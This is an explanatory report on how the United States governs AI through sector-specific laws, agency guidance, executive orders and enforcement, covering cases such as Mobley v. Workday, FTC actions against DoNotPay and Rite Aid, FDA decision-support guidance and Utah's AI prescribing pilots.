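# The US approach to AI governance: sectoral rules, notice and explanation, and corporate self-regulation

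## How the United States makes rules for AI without one AI law

The United States has no single law on artificial intelligence (AI). Companies that build or use AI there must mainly follow older laws on matters such as lending, medicine, hiring and advertising, along with a growing number of state laws that specifically address AI. Federal agencies publish advice on how the older laws apply, and the largest AI companies have also made their own promises.

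Congress has never passed a comprehensive AI law, meaning one statute that sets rules for AI across all industries. The Congressional Research Service, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), counted hundreds of bills since 2017 that contained the term "artificial intelligence", of which fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those laws were provisions inside spending or defense bills, and many of the others concerned how the government studies, buys or uses AI. None gave an agency broad authority over the development or use of AI. The best-known AI measure since then, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, is narrow. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires online platforms to take them down.

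The US approach is usually contrasted with the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk, whatever the industry. Since February 2, 2025, the Act has banned some uses, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Systems that may determine who gets a job, a loan or a public service count as high-risk. Their makers may sell them only after an assessment and must keep monitoring them afterward. Other systems must meet transparency requirements, and the Act has separate provisions for general-purpose models. A company can therefore look up its system's category in one law. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics say the Act creates barriers for companies that develop and deploy AI.

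The United States has no single AI law. It regulates AI by sector, which means the rules come from the law of the industry where a company uses it. Most of these rules don't mention software. A ban on racial discrimination in lending, for example, applies whether a loan officer, a points table or a language model made the decision. Deadlock in Congress partly explains this approach, but a bipartisan House task force also endorsed it in December 2024, as did the White House in March 2026.

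Supporters of a broad federal law expect it to reduce legal uncertainty and raise public trust. Opponents answer that existing statutes already cover the risks, and that new requirements would most burden small companies with few resources for compliance. Part of the disagreement is about what a law should regulate. Lawmakers can regulate the technology itself, for instance by requiring reports from anyone who trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power. They can regulate one kind of use in every industry, as the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which never passed, would have done by making large companies assess their automated decisions about jobs, housing and credit. They can also regulate uses within one industry. Rules about the technology give more targeted oversight but become outdated quickly. For example, no known model reached one computing threshold in October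 2023, but by May 2025 at least one model, xAI's Grok-3, had exceeded it.

### Statutes, regulations, guidance, orders and enforcement

News reports often call all of these "rules", though they differ a great deal in force.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | How it comes undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress or a state legislature, normally with the signature of the president or governor | Everyone it describes, companies included | The legislature repeals it, or a court strikes it down; a valid federal statute can also displace a state one |
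| Regulation | An agency, using power that a statute gives it, usually after a round of public comment | Companies and people within the agency's remit | The agency usually has to go through the same procedure again; a court can set it aside and Congress can override it |
| Guidance | An agency, often without public comment | No company directly, though the statute behind it still binds | The agency withdraws it, if it likes from one day to the next |
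| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies; companies only where a statute lets the president reach them | This president or the next signs another order |
| Enforcement action | An agency or an attorney general, against a named company | That company, through a settlement or judgment | A court dismisses or reverses it, or the parties agree to change its terms |

Guidance matters more in practice than its legal status suggests. The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, is voluntary. *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, describes it as an increasingly common baseline in procurement and contracts, and companies must follow it if their contract requires it. Guidance may also restate an existing legal duty. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices consumer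 lending, told lenders that using a complex AI model does not excuse them from giving rejected applicants the notice that the law requires. Lenders would still owe that notice if the Bureau withdrew its guidance, because the duty comes from statute and regulation.

Executive orders, which attract the most attention, are instructions from a president to the executive branch. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws is typical. It gives tasks and deadlines to the attorney general, the Commerce Department and other agencies, imposes no duty on any AI company, and disclaims any right that a person could enforce in court (Federal Register, 2025). By late May 2026, according to K&L Gates, the Justice Department had set up the litigation task force that the order called for, but the Commerce Department's review of state laws and a policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission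 (FTC), both due within 90 days, were still unfinished.

An executive order can impose duties on companies when a statute gives the president the power to do so. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defense, to require developers of certain powerful AI models to report to the government on how they trained and tested those models. The requirement ended when the order was revoked.

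Enforcement actions work case by case. In February 2025, for example, the FTC required the company DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for falsely advertising that its AI could produce valid legal documents as a real lawyer would. The outcome bound only DoNotPay, but even without new legislation, other companies could learn from it what the FTC regards as deception.

### Who holds which power

Congress can legislate on nearly anything that touches interstate commerce, and its valid statutes override conflicting state law (preemption). Agencies have only the powers Congress gives them, and it has given none of them a general mandate over AI. Courts decide what the statutes mean. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. This limits how far agencies can regulate AI by extending old statutes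 to new software, since a judge may now interpret those statutes differently.

States can legislate for the health, safety and welfare of their residents without authorization from Congress, unless federal law or the Constitution prevents it, and they have used this power heavily. The law firm Goodwin reported in *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) that about 150 AI-related bills became state law in 2025 and that legislatures were considering more than 1,500 by June 2026. Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions begin to apply on January 1, 2027.

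Each state also has an attorney general, who enforces state law and, where Congress allows it, some federal law. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells generative AI to hospitals, over the company's claims about its product's accuracy. Texas brought the case under a general consumer protection law, and the law firm HSF Kramer calls it the first state consumer protection case about generative AI. Because voters in most states elect the attorney general separately, such cases can continue when a new administration in Washington no longer pursues them.

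Some statutes give injured people a private right of action, which lets them sue a company themselves instead of relying on a regulator to act. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal statute against discrimination in lending, gives borrowers this right. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which underlies the federal medical privacy rules, does not give it to patients, so a patient whose records a hospital has mishandled must rely on regulators or find a claim under state law. Whether to include the right is among the most contested questions in any technology bill. Supporters point out that agencies have small staffs and changing priorities, while opponents fear many costly lawsuits over technical violations. The White House raised a similar concern in March 2026, when it advised Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" in connection with child safety.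 The SECURE Data Act, a privacy bill from House Republicans, contains no private right of action.

### One model, three buyers

Suppose that a hospital, a bank and an employer each buy access to the same language model, a system that reads and writes text.

A hospital might use an AI system to summarize patients' records. HIPAA's privacy rules govern what the hospital may send to the system's vendor and on what terms. The Food and Drug Administration can regulate software marketed for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, but normally not a tool for routine paperwork. State law covers malpractice and professional licenses, and some states also have laws on AI. Illinois, for example, forbids using AI in place of a licensed therapist.

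The bank uses the model to help assess loan applications, so the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies, as does the Fair Credit Reporting Act if the bank relies on credit reports. Federal or state supervisors also examine the bank. State officials can act too. For example, the Massachusetts attorney general alleged that AI models at the lender Earnest disadvantaged minority borrowers. HSF Kramer reports that Earnest settled for $2.5 million and accepted requirements on how it governs its algorithms.

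The third firm uses the model to rank job applicants. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids employment discrimination by race, sex, religion and some other traits, and the Americans with Disabilities Act both apply to that ranking. In New York City, the employer may also need to commission a bias audit, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool in advance. K&L Gates notes that a company remains responsible for a system it uses even if it bought the system from a vendor.

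In each case, which law applies depends on how the buyer uses the model, not on the buyer's industry. If the hospital uses the same model to sort job applications from nurses, employment law applies to the hospital just as it would to a retailer.

This arrangement regulates the three buyers fairly closely and the model's developer much less. If the model tends to misread a certain dialect of English, the flaw might appear as a medical error, a refused loan and a missed interview. Three sets of officials might each see only part of the evidence, and none of them is responsible for examining the model itself. California and New York have begun to fill this gap for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, by requiring them to adopt safety frameworks and report certain incidents. At the federal level, the developer is subject to the general ban on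 unfair or deceptive practices, its contractual obligations, and a set of largely voluntary arrangements with the White House.

### Federal policy since 2023

Without an overarching AI statute, presidents have set the direction of federal policy. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that executive orders primarily define the national regulatory landscape. That describes stated federal policy fairly, but most of the duties that a bank or hospital must obey come from other sources.

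President Biden signed the first major executive order of this period on October 30, 2023. It gave more than 50 federal agencies over 100 tasks, ranging from safety testing to civil rights, and imposed reporting duties on developers of powerful models. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed an order that made American "global AI dominance" the aim and called for a plan to achieve it. The White House published the plan, America's AI Action Plan, in July 2025. It covered removing regulation, building data centers and exporting American AI. Because it was a strategy, it created no new legal duties for companies.

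The order against state AI laws followed in December 2025. It also told White House advisers to draft a recommendation for federal legislation, which the White House published on March 20, 2026 as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In it, the White House advised Congress to create no new federal rulemaking body for AI, to rely on existing regulators and "industry-led standards", and to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) stresses that the framework is not binding. Its proposals can become law only if Congress enacts them.

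Concern about the most capable models has since led the White House to work more closely with the companies that make them. An order of June 2, 2026 asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) describes the framework as voluntary. On September 29, the White House released another order and an industry accord, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). In early December, the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

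How voluntary all this remains is debatable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would require government approval before an advanced model is released, and says the bill would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

That bill, the MONITOR Act, was one of three serious proposals on frontier AI before Congress on December 4, 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Congress had passed none of them by then, nor any comprehensive AI statute. Even if one of these bills passed, it would deal mainly with the developers of the most advanced systems. Hospitals, banks and employers would still find most of their duties in the laws of their own fields.

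## Rules and guidance sector by sector

Many of the statutes that apply to AI in the United States are decades older than the systems they now cover. Congress passed Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its main powers over medical devices in 1976. These laws apply to AI because they impose duties on a defined activity or product, such as hiring workers or devices that diagnose disease. A statute covers an AI system if the system fits that definition, given how it is sold or used. How the software works matters only where the definition mentions it.

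It is often unclear whether a new product fits an old definition, so agencies usually explain their view in guidance.

| Field | What the law regulates | Binding law | Guidance on AI or models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Products for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act; FDA device regulations | FDA guidance on decision-support software (January 2026) |
| Banking | The safety and soundness of banks | Federal banking statutes, which forbid unsafe or unsound practices | SR 26-2 on model risk (April 2026) |
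| Hiring | Employers' treatment of applicants and workers | Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination | Federal AI guidance from 2022 and 2023, which the agency removed in January 2025 |
| Insurance | How insurers sell, price and pay claims | State insurance statutes | Model bulletin from state regulators (December 2023) |

### When medical software is a device

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. So the same language model can be a device when one company sells it to detect pneumonia, but not when another sells it to type up doctors' notes. Before selling most moderate-risk devices, makers must show the FDA that their product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The riskiest devices need clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorized more than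 1,200 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images.

Congress narrowed the definition in 2016. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some software that helps with medical decisions. The conditions appear in the agency's guidance, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes. Decision-support software escapes the definition only if it meets all four:

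- It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or continuous readings such as a heart trace.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

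The FDA issued its first final guidance on these conditions in 2022. Under that guidance, the agency treated software as a device if the software gave a doctor a single answer instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added limits Congress never wrote.

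The 2026 guidance, which the FDA issued on January 6 and replaced with a new version on January 29, is looser. If only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, a policy called enforcement discretion. The product is still legally a device, but its maker can sell it without review. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA can withdraw this discretion if it sees a need. A company relying on it is therefore less secure than one whose product Congress has exempted.

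The FDA draws fine distinctions in its examples. Software doesn't need FDA review to estimate a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA will still oversee it. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the guidance is unclear about time frames in between. A program can also turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft report that proposes a diagnosis without review, but it needs review if it analyzes the scan itself.

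The FDA is stricter about urgent decisions because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion. A doctor with a few minutes to act has little chance to check the software's reasoning, so the FDA does not consider time-critical software to allow the doctor an independent review.

That condition is also hard to apply to language models, because nobody can fully trace their answers. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the general method, the data behind it and the results of testing, along with any relevant gaps in the patient's information. A doctor could have all this and still not know why the model recommended one drug over another for a particular patient. Gonzalez and Newberger expect the new guidance to require less detail than the old one, and they welcome this for companies with complex or secret algorithms. They also question whether the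 FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score that nobody has properly validated can mislead a doctor. The agency made these changes without asking for public comment.

### The disclosure rule for AI in health records

Hospitals also buy predictive tools as part of their electronic health record software. A different federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies this software. Certification is voluntary for software makers, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A condition of certification can therefore affect almost the whole market.

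From January 2025, ONC required certified software with a predictive tool to give its users 31 facts about that tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these included who built and funded the tool, which patients it was for, what data it learned from, how well it performed and what its known risks were. People in the field call such a summary a model card. This one was for hospitals and clinicians, and did not tell patients that a hospital was using AI on them. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

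ONC is now abolishing these requirements. In December 2025 it proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and to drop the model cards. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's deregulation policy. The final rule of October 26, 2026 removed only 14 criteria but did eliminate the model cards (Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026)). The rule was published on October 28 and takes effect 60 days later, except for a few amendments that take effect on January 1, 2027 (ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026)).

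The argument about usefulness is hard to assess because ONC proposed to abolish the model cards less than a year after they became compulsory. That left little time to study whether clinicians read them or whether hospitals bought better tools because of them. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, though small hospitals have less bargaining power than large chains. FDA policy also still puts some pressure on developers to disclose, because those who want to avoid device review have to let doctors examine the basis for a recommendation.

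### Model risk in banking

Banks have long used statistical models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate losses. No federal statute sets general rules for building these models, but the law forbids unsafe or unsound banking practices, which could include lending heavily on the basis of a faulty model. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation examine banks and can order them to stop such practices.

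In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which asked banks to test a model before using it, have qualified people outside the development team challenge it, and keep checking its results afterward. The agencies replaced most of this guidance on April 17, 2026, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps those basic ideas but applies them more narrowly. It defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, which excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They tell banks to base how closely they examine a model on how much money depends on it and how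 important its purpose is.

The Federal Reserve's text also confirms that the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. A footnote describes both as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls. The guidance still covers other AI models.

If a bank uses a machine-learning credit model to estimate each applicant's chance of default, the guidance applies to that model. If the bank adds a language model that summarizes applicants' bank statements for the credit model, the guidance does not apply to the language model, even though its mistakes could change the score. This is odd, because supervisors have a shared standard for the older, better-understood technology but none yet for the newer one. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions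 unanswered* makes a similar complaint, particularly about AI agents.

The agencies plan to ask the public for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*. In July 2026, CRA still described the request as planned.

Despite the exclusion, the agencies can still act if a bank's poor control of any model, including a language model, leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, although they say that failing to follow the guidance will not by itself lead to criticism from supervisors. The guidance defines model risk as the risk of adverse financial consequences, so it gives little direct protection to a borrower whom an accurate and profitable model treats unfairly. Lending law protects that borrower, partly by giving a right to be told the reasons for a refusal.

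### Hiring tools and Title VII

Title VII forbids employers with at least 15 workers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Intentionally treating someone worse because of one of these traits is called disparate treatment. An employer can also break the law unintentionally through disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately excludes one group. Disparate impact matters a great deal for AI because a model trained on a firm's past hires may favor people who resemble them, even if nobody designed it to consider race or sex.

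A disparate impact case has three steps. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an effective alternative that discriminates less.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, explained in May 2023 how to apply them to hiring software. In its example, 80 white and 40 Black applicants take a personality test that an algorithm scores. Forty-eight of the white applicants (60%) and 12 of the Black applicants (30%) pass, so the Black pass rate is half the white rate. Under a rule of thumb from 1978, a ratio below four-fifths suggests a disparity that needs a closer look, but it is not conclusive. The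 EEOC also warned that an employer could be liable for a vendor's tool even if the vendor had wrongly assured the employer that the tool was fair. Separate guidance from 2022 dealt with software that screens out people with disabilities.

In January 2025, days after President Trump took office, the EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website. In April, the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases the lowest priority. In September, the EEOC moved to close pending complaints based on disparate impact alone, although Congress had not amended Title VII.

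Employers therefore have the same duties to applicants as before. They may not use a screening tool to discriminate intentionally, and they must be able to justify any tool that produces a disparate impact. The Americans with Disabilities Act still requires them to provide reasonable accommodations, such as another format for an applicant whose disability prevents a fair result on an automated test.

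Employers no longer have current EEOC guidance on how to check for compliance. A company can still calculate pass rates the way the EEOC's 2023 document did, but it can no longer cite that document as the agency's current view. Applicants have less reason to expect federal help with a disparate impact claim, so they depend more on private lawsuits and state law.

The change in actual enforcement may be smaller than it sounds. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the president's order, the EEOC had never itself sued an employer over the use of AI. The closest case was against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company that paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle claims that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The software applied a simple age cutoff, and an employer can break discrimination law that way as easily as with AI.

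### Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of these laws is a private lawsuit against Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems. Derek Mobley says that companies using Workday's screening software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

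Workday argued first that it was not the applicants' employer. But Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination also cover an employer's agents. The court allowed the claims to proceed because Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was an agent, as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley. If the agent theory survives, a single lawsuit against a vendor could cover screening at many employers.

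On May 16, 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, in which applicants aged 40 or over could receive notice and choose to join. The legal standard at this stage is low. Lin reasoned that shared evidence could answer the central question of whether Workday's system had a disparate impact on older applicants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Workday could argue later that the applicants' situations were too different to be handled collectively.

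A ruling of March 6, 2026 bears on the value of agency guidance. Workday argued that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets current employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. It also argued that an earlier ruling in favor of applicants no longer counted after *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that ended automatic deference to agencies. Lin rejected both arguments. According to HR Dive (2026), she found that the earlier ruling had not depended on deference and that the EEOC's longstanding view was persuasive in its own right. Courts may still give weight to an agency's reading if it is well reasoned and consistent, so guidance that an agency issues in one administration and removes in the next is unlikely to get much weight.

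In June, Lin let claims under California law proceed even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software penalizes signs of illness, such as gaps in a work history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says its tools consider only job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

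On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to end the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings, which concern three features that employers can switch on or off. Workday says that for most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that any of these features assessed them. It adds that applicants described the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled at least one feature as they did from nearly 500 employers that had enabled none. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

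Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data from the case contain no ages. A disparate impact claim depends on comparing groups, so a vendor that never records a trait can say that its software ignores the trait, and applicants may struggle to prove otherwise. Many applicants also do not know when an employer has used AI on them, which experts cite as one reason such lawsuits are few.

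### A voluntary framework and a bulletin for insurers

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for organizations in any industry. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means deciding who is responsible for AI risks. Mapping means working out where a system will operate and whom it could harm, and measuring means testing for those harms. Managing means choosing which risks to reduce and what to do when something fails. A hospital and a bank can both follow these steps, but the framework does not specify how many errors are acceptable for either one.

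A 2024 supplement applies NIST's framework to generative AI, which the bank guidance leaves out. Other laws can give the supplement legal weight. Texas's AI statute, for example, gives companies a possible defense if they follow the supplement or a comparable framework. But NIST can revise the framework at any time, and in July 2025 the White House recommended removing its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

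States are the main regulators of insurance. Their commissioners work together in the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. The association cannot bind insurers, so the bulletin takes effect only in states whose regulators issue it. About half the states had issued it by 2025.

In their bulletin, the commissioners remind insurers that decisions made with AI must comply with existing insurance law, including the bans on unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination. They expect each insurer to have a written program for its AI systems, make senior managers responsible for it, and check tools from vendors. They also list the records an examiner may ask to see. Unlike the federal bank guidance, the bulletin covers generative AI, so a regulator may ask an insurer specific questions about a language model it uses on claims. A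 bank using the same model on loans has no equivalent federal text to prepare from.

### Utah's experiments with AI prescribing

State law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe medicine. In Utah, a state office can relax such rules for a company testing AI, for a limited time and on agreed terms. Under one such agreement, an AI system renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

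A second pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, goes further by letting the AI start a treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a system from Nolla Health can prescribe for acne without a doctor's visit. It may choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterward, and after that checks only a weekly sample.

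This design lets the regulator see some evidence before it gives up some control, and it limits the harm from a mistake. It would suit riskier drugs less well, because rare errors matter more with a blood thinner than with an acne cream, and a clean record over the first 500 patients would rule out only frequent errors. If the system made a serious error in one case out of 1,000, there would be about a 61% chance that no such error occurred among those patients.

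Utah can relax only its own rules. The FDA considers software a device if it makes recommendations to patients instead of professionals. As long as a physician approves each prescription, the company can argue that its software supports a professional, but that argument weakens once the physician reviews only a sample of them. Regulators of medical practice and of medical products could therefore reach different conclusions about the same system.

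### The argument over the sectoral approach

The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, made the main official case for regulating by sector in its December 2024 report. It recommended that existing regulators use their powers over AI in their own fields, and that Congress act in steps instead of trying to settle everything in one law.

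Much of the case for regulating AI by sector rests on expertise. The FDA has staff who know why a prediction about the next 24 hours is riskier than one about the next decade, and bank examiners know how lenders hide bad loans. A new AI agency would have to hire such people or rely on the existing agencies' staff. Regulators who know a field can also match the burden to the danger, as the FDA does when it leaves alone software that drafts discharge papers. A general statute would have to draw hundreds of these distinctions in advance or leave them to the same agencies.

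Existing law also provides remedies. Mobley could sue under statutes from 1964, 1967 and 1990 without waiting for Congress to define AI. Courts have spent decades working out what counts as discrimination in hiring, and that case law still applies when an employer replaces a recruiter with a program.

Critics reply that sectoral rules leave gaps. For example, software that uses a patient's records to estimate the risk of a heart attack over several years may avoid FDA review under the 2026 guidance, and ONC will soon stop requiring its maker to disclose how it performs. Each agency had its own reasons, but neither was responsible for checking what oversight would remain after both had acted. Supporters can answer that Congress can close a specific gap by amending the relevant statute, as it did when it changed the definition of a device in 2016. That is a smaller task than passing a comprehensive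 law, although Congress still has to notice the gap and agree on how to close it.

Agencies also differ in their ability to enforce rules. Examiners regularly visit large banks, whereas the EEOC mostly waits for complaints from applicants who may not know that software rejected them. Private lawsuits provide some enforcement, but they are slow. *Mobley* is in its fourth year, and the court has not reached the main question. The task force recognized part of this problem and recommended that financial regulators increase their expertise in AI. A comprehensive law would not remove the problem, since the staff to enforce it would still need funding.

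Some agencies' guidance changes with the administration more than others'. SR 11-7 lasted 15 years under three presidents, while the EEOC's explanation of Title VII and AI lasted less than two years. Regulations are harder to undo than guidance, though ONC did abolish its model cards after a formal proposal and ten months. Statutes have been the most stable, but an administration can decline to enforce one it dislikes, and the same would be true of a comprehensive AI act.

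General-purpose models are the hardest problem for the sectoral approach because their developers belong to no sector, so better sector rules would not reach them. A company that markets a chatbot as a general assistant can argue that it is not selling a medical device, even if millions of people ask the chatbot about their symptoms. The bank guidance acknowledges that vendors may withhold the code, data or methods behind their products, and a bank may then have to judge a model mostly by its results. Employers are in much the same position. Among federal laws, the ban on unfair or deceptive practices comes closest to covering a model across industries.

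## The ban on unfair and deceptive practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The ban mentions no particular industry or technology, so it applies to a company that sells a chatbot just as it does to a car dealer. Congress exempted a few kinds of business, such as banks and airlines, from the FTC's authority, but other agencies enforce similar bans against them.

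The FTC has one test for deception and another for unfairness. A practice that fails either one is illegal.

### Deception

The FTC's test for deception dates from a policy statement of 1983. As the FTC (2016) restates it, a practice is deceptive if it meets these conditions:

- A company makes a claim, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
- It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably under the circumstances.
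- The matter is material, meaning that it would probably affect what consumers do or decide about the product.

The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone. It also does not have to prove actual injury, as Fair (2019) explains in an outline of advertising law. A company can also deceive by leaving information out, and the FTC's 1983 statement gives the example of selling systematically defective products without adequate disclosure. Vague boasts usually don't count as deceptive, because reasonable people don't rely on them. A company can call its chatbot "brilliant" without evidence, but it needs good grounds to say that the chatbot answers tax questions as accurately as an accountant.

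In September 2024 the FTC announced cases against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* notes that three of them concerned deceptive business opportunities, an old kind of fraud. The FTC alleged that the sellers had promised people large incomes from online stores that used AI. These cases fit the test easily, because the promised income was the claim and few people would have paid without it, which made it material. The FTC did not need to examine how any software worked.

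DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the product's work matched a human lawyer's. The alleged offense was the advertising claim, so a more modest advertisement for the same software might have been lawful.

### Unfairness

A practice can be unfair even if the company has told no lies. In the 1970s the FTC used its power over unfair practices against those it thought violated public policy, and Congress objected. The agency adopted a narrower test in 1980, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1994. The FTC (2003) later said that it had misused the power in the 1970s and then overcorrected by almost entirely avoiding unfairness cases in the 1990s.

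Under the statute, a practice is unfair only if all of the following are true:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. This usually means harm to their money, health or safety. A small loss can be enough if many people suffer it, but emotional distress alone usually isn't.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

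The last condition keeps the FTC from treating every imperfect product as unfair. TechFreedom's *The FTC Used to Care About Tradeoffs* quotes an example from the 1980 policy statement, in which a seller who leaves out complex technical data may make it harder for buyers to choose but may also be able to charge them less.

In December 2023 the FTC brought an unfairness case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The agency alleged that from at least October 2012 to July 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it had marked as likely shoplifters (Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*). The company's photos of these people were often poor security-camera images (Bloomberg Law's *Rite Aid Banned From AI Facial Recognition by FTC After Misuse*, 2023). The privacy advocacy group EPIC writes in *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of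 Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* that Rite Aid never assessed the system's accuracy and that employees recorded thousands of false matches. EPIC also says that Rite Aid used the system disproportionately in neighborhoods where the largest group of residents was not white.

The FTC said that employees had followed and searched innocent customers and called the police on them, so the alleged injury went beyond embarrassment. Customers could not reasonably avoid this because Rite Aid had not told them about the system. Even a sign at the door might not have helped much, because customers could not have known from it whether the software would mistake them for thieves. Preventing theft is a real benefit, but the FTC's complaint was about missing safeguards. Rite Aid could have tested the system and trained its staff and still caught shoplifters.

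Rite Aid settled, accepting a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and agreeing to delete the images it had collected, along with any algorithms built from them. A company that kept such algorithms would still profit from data it should not have used. VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years* reports that Rite Aid "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the disputed facts or on whether this use of facial recognition was unfair.

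### Rytr and tools that other people misuse

Rytr, the fifth company in Operation AI Comply, sells an AI writing assistant that could draft customer reviews. The FTC accused Rytr of giving other people the means to deceive consumers, and of acting unfairly by offering a service that could produce large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr agreed to a December 2024 order that banned it from offering any service for generating reviews. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman the next month.

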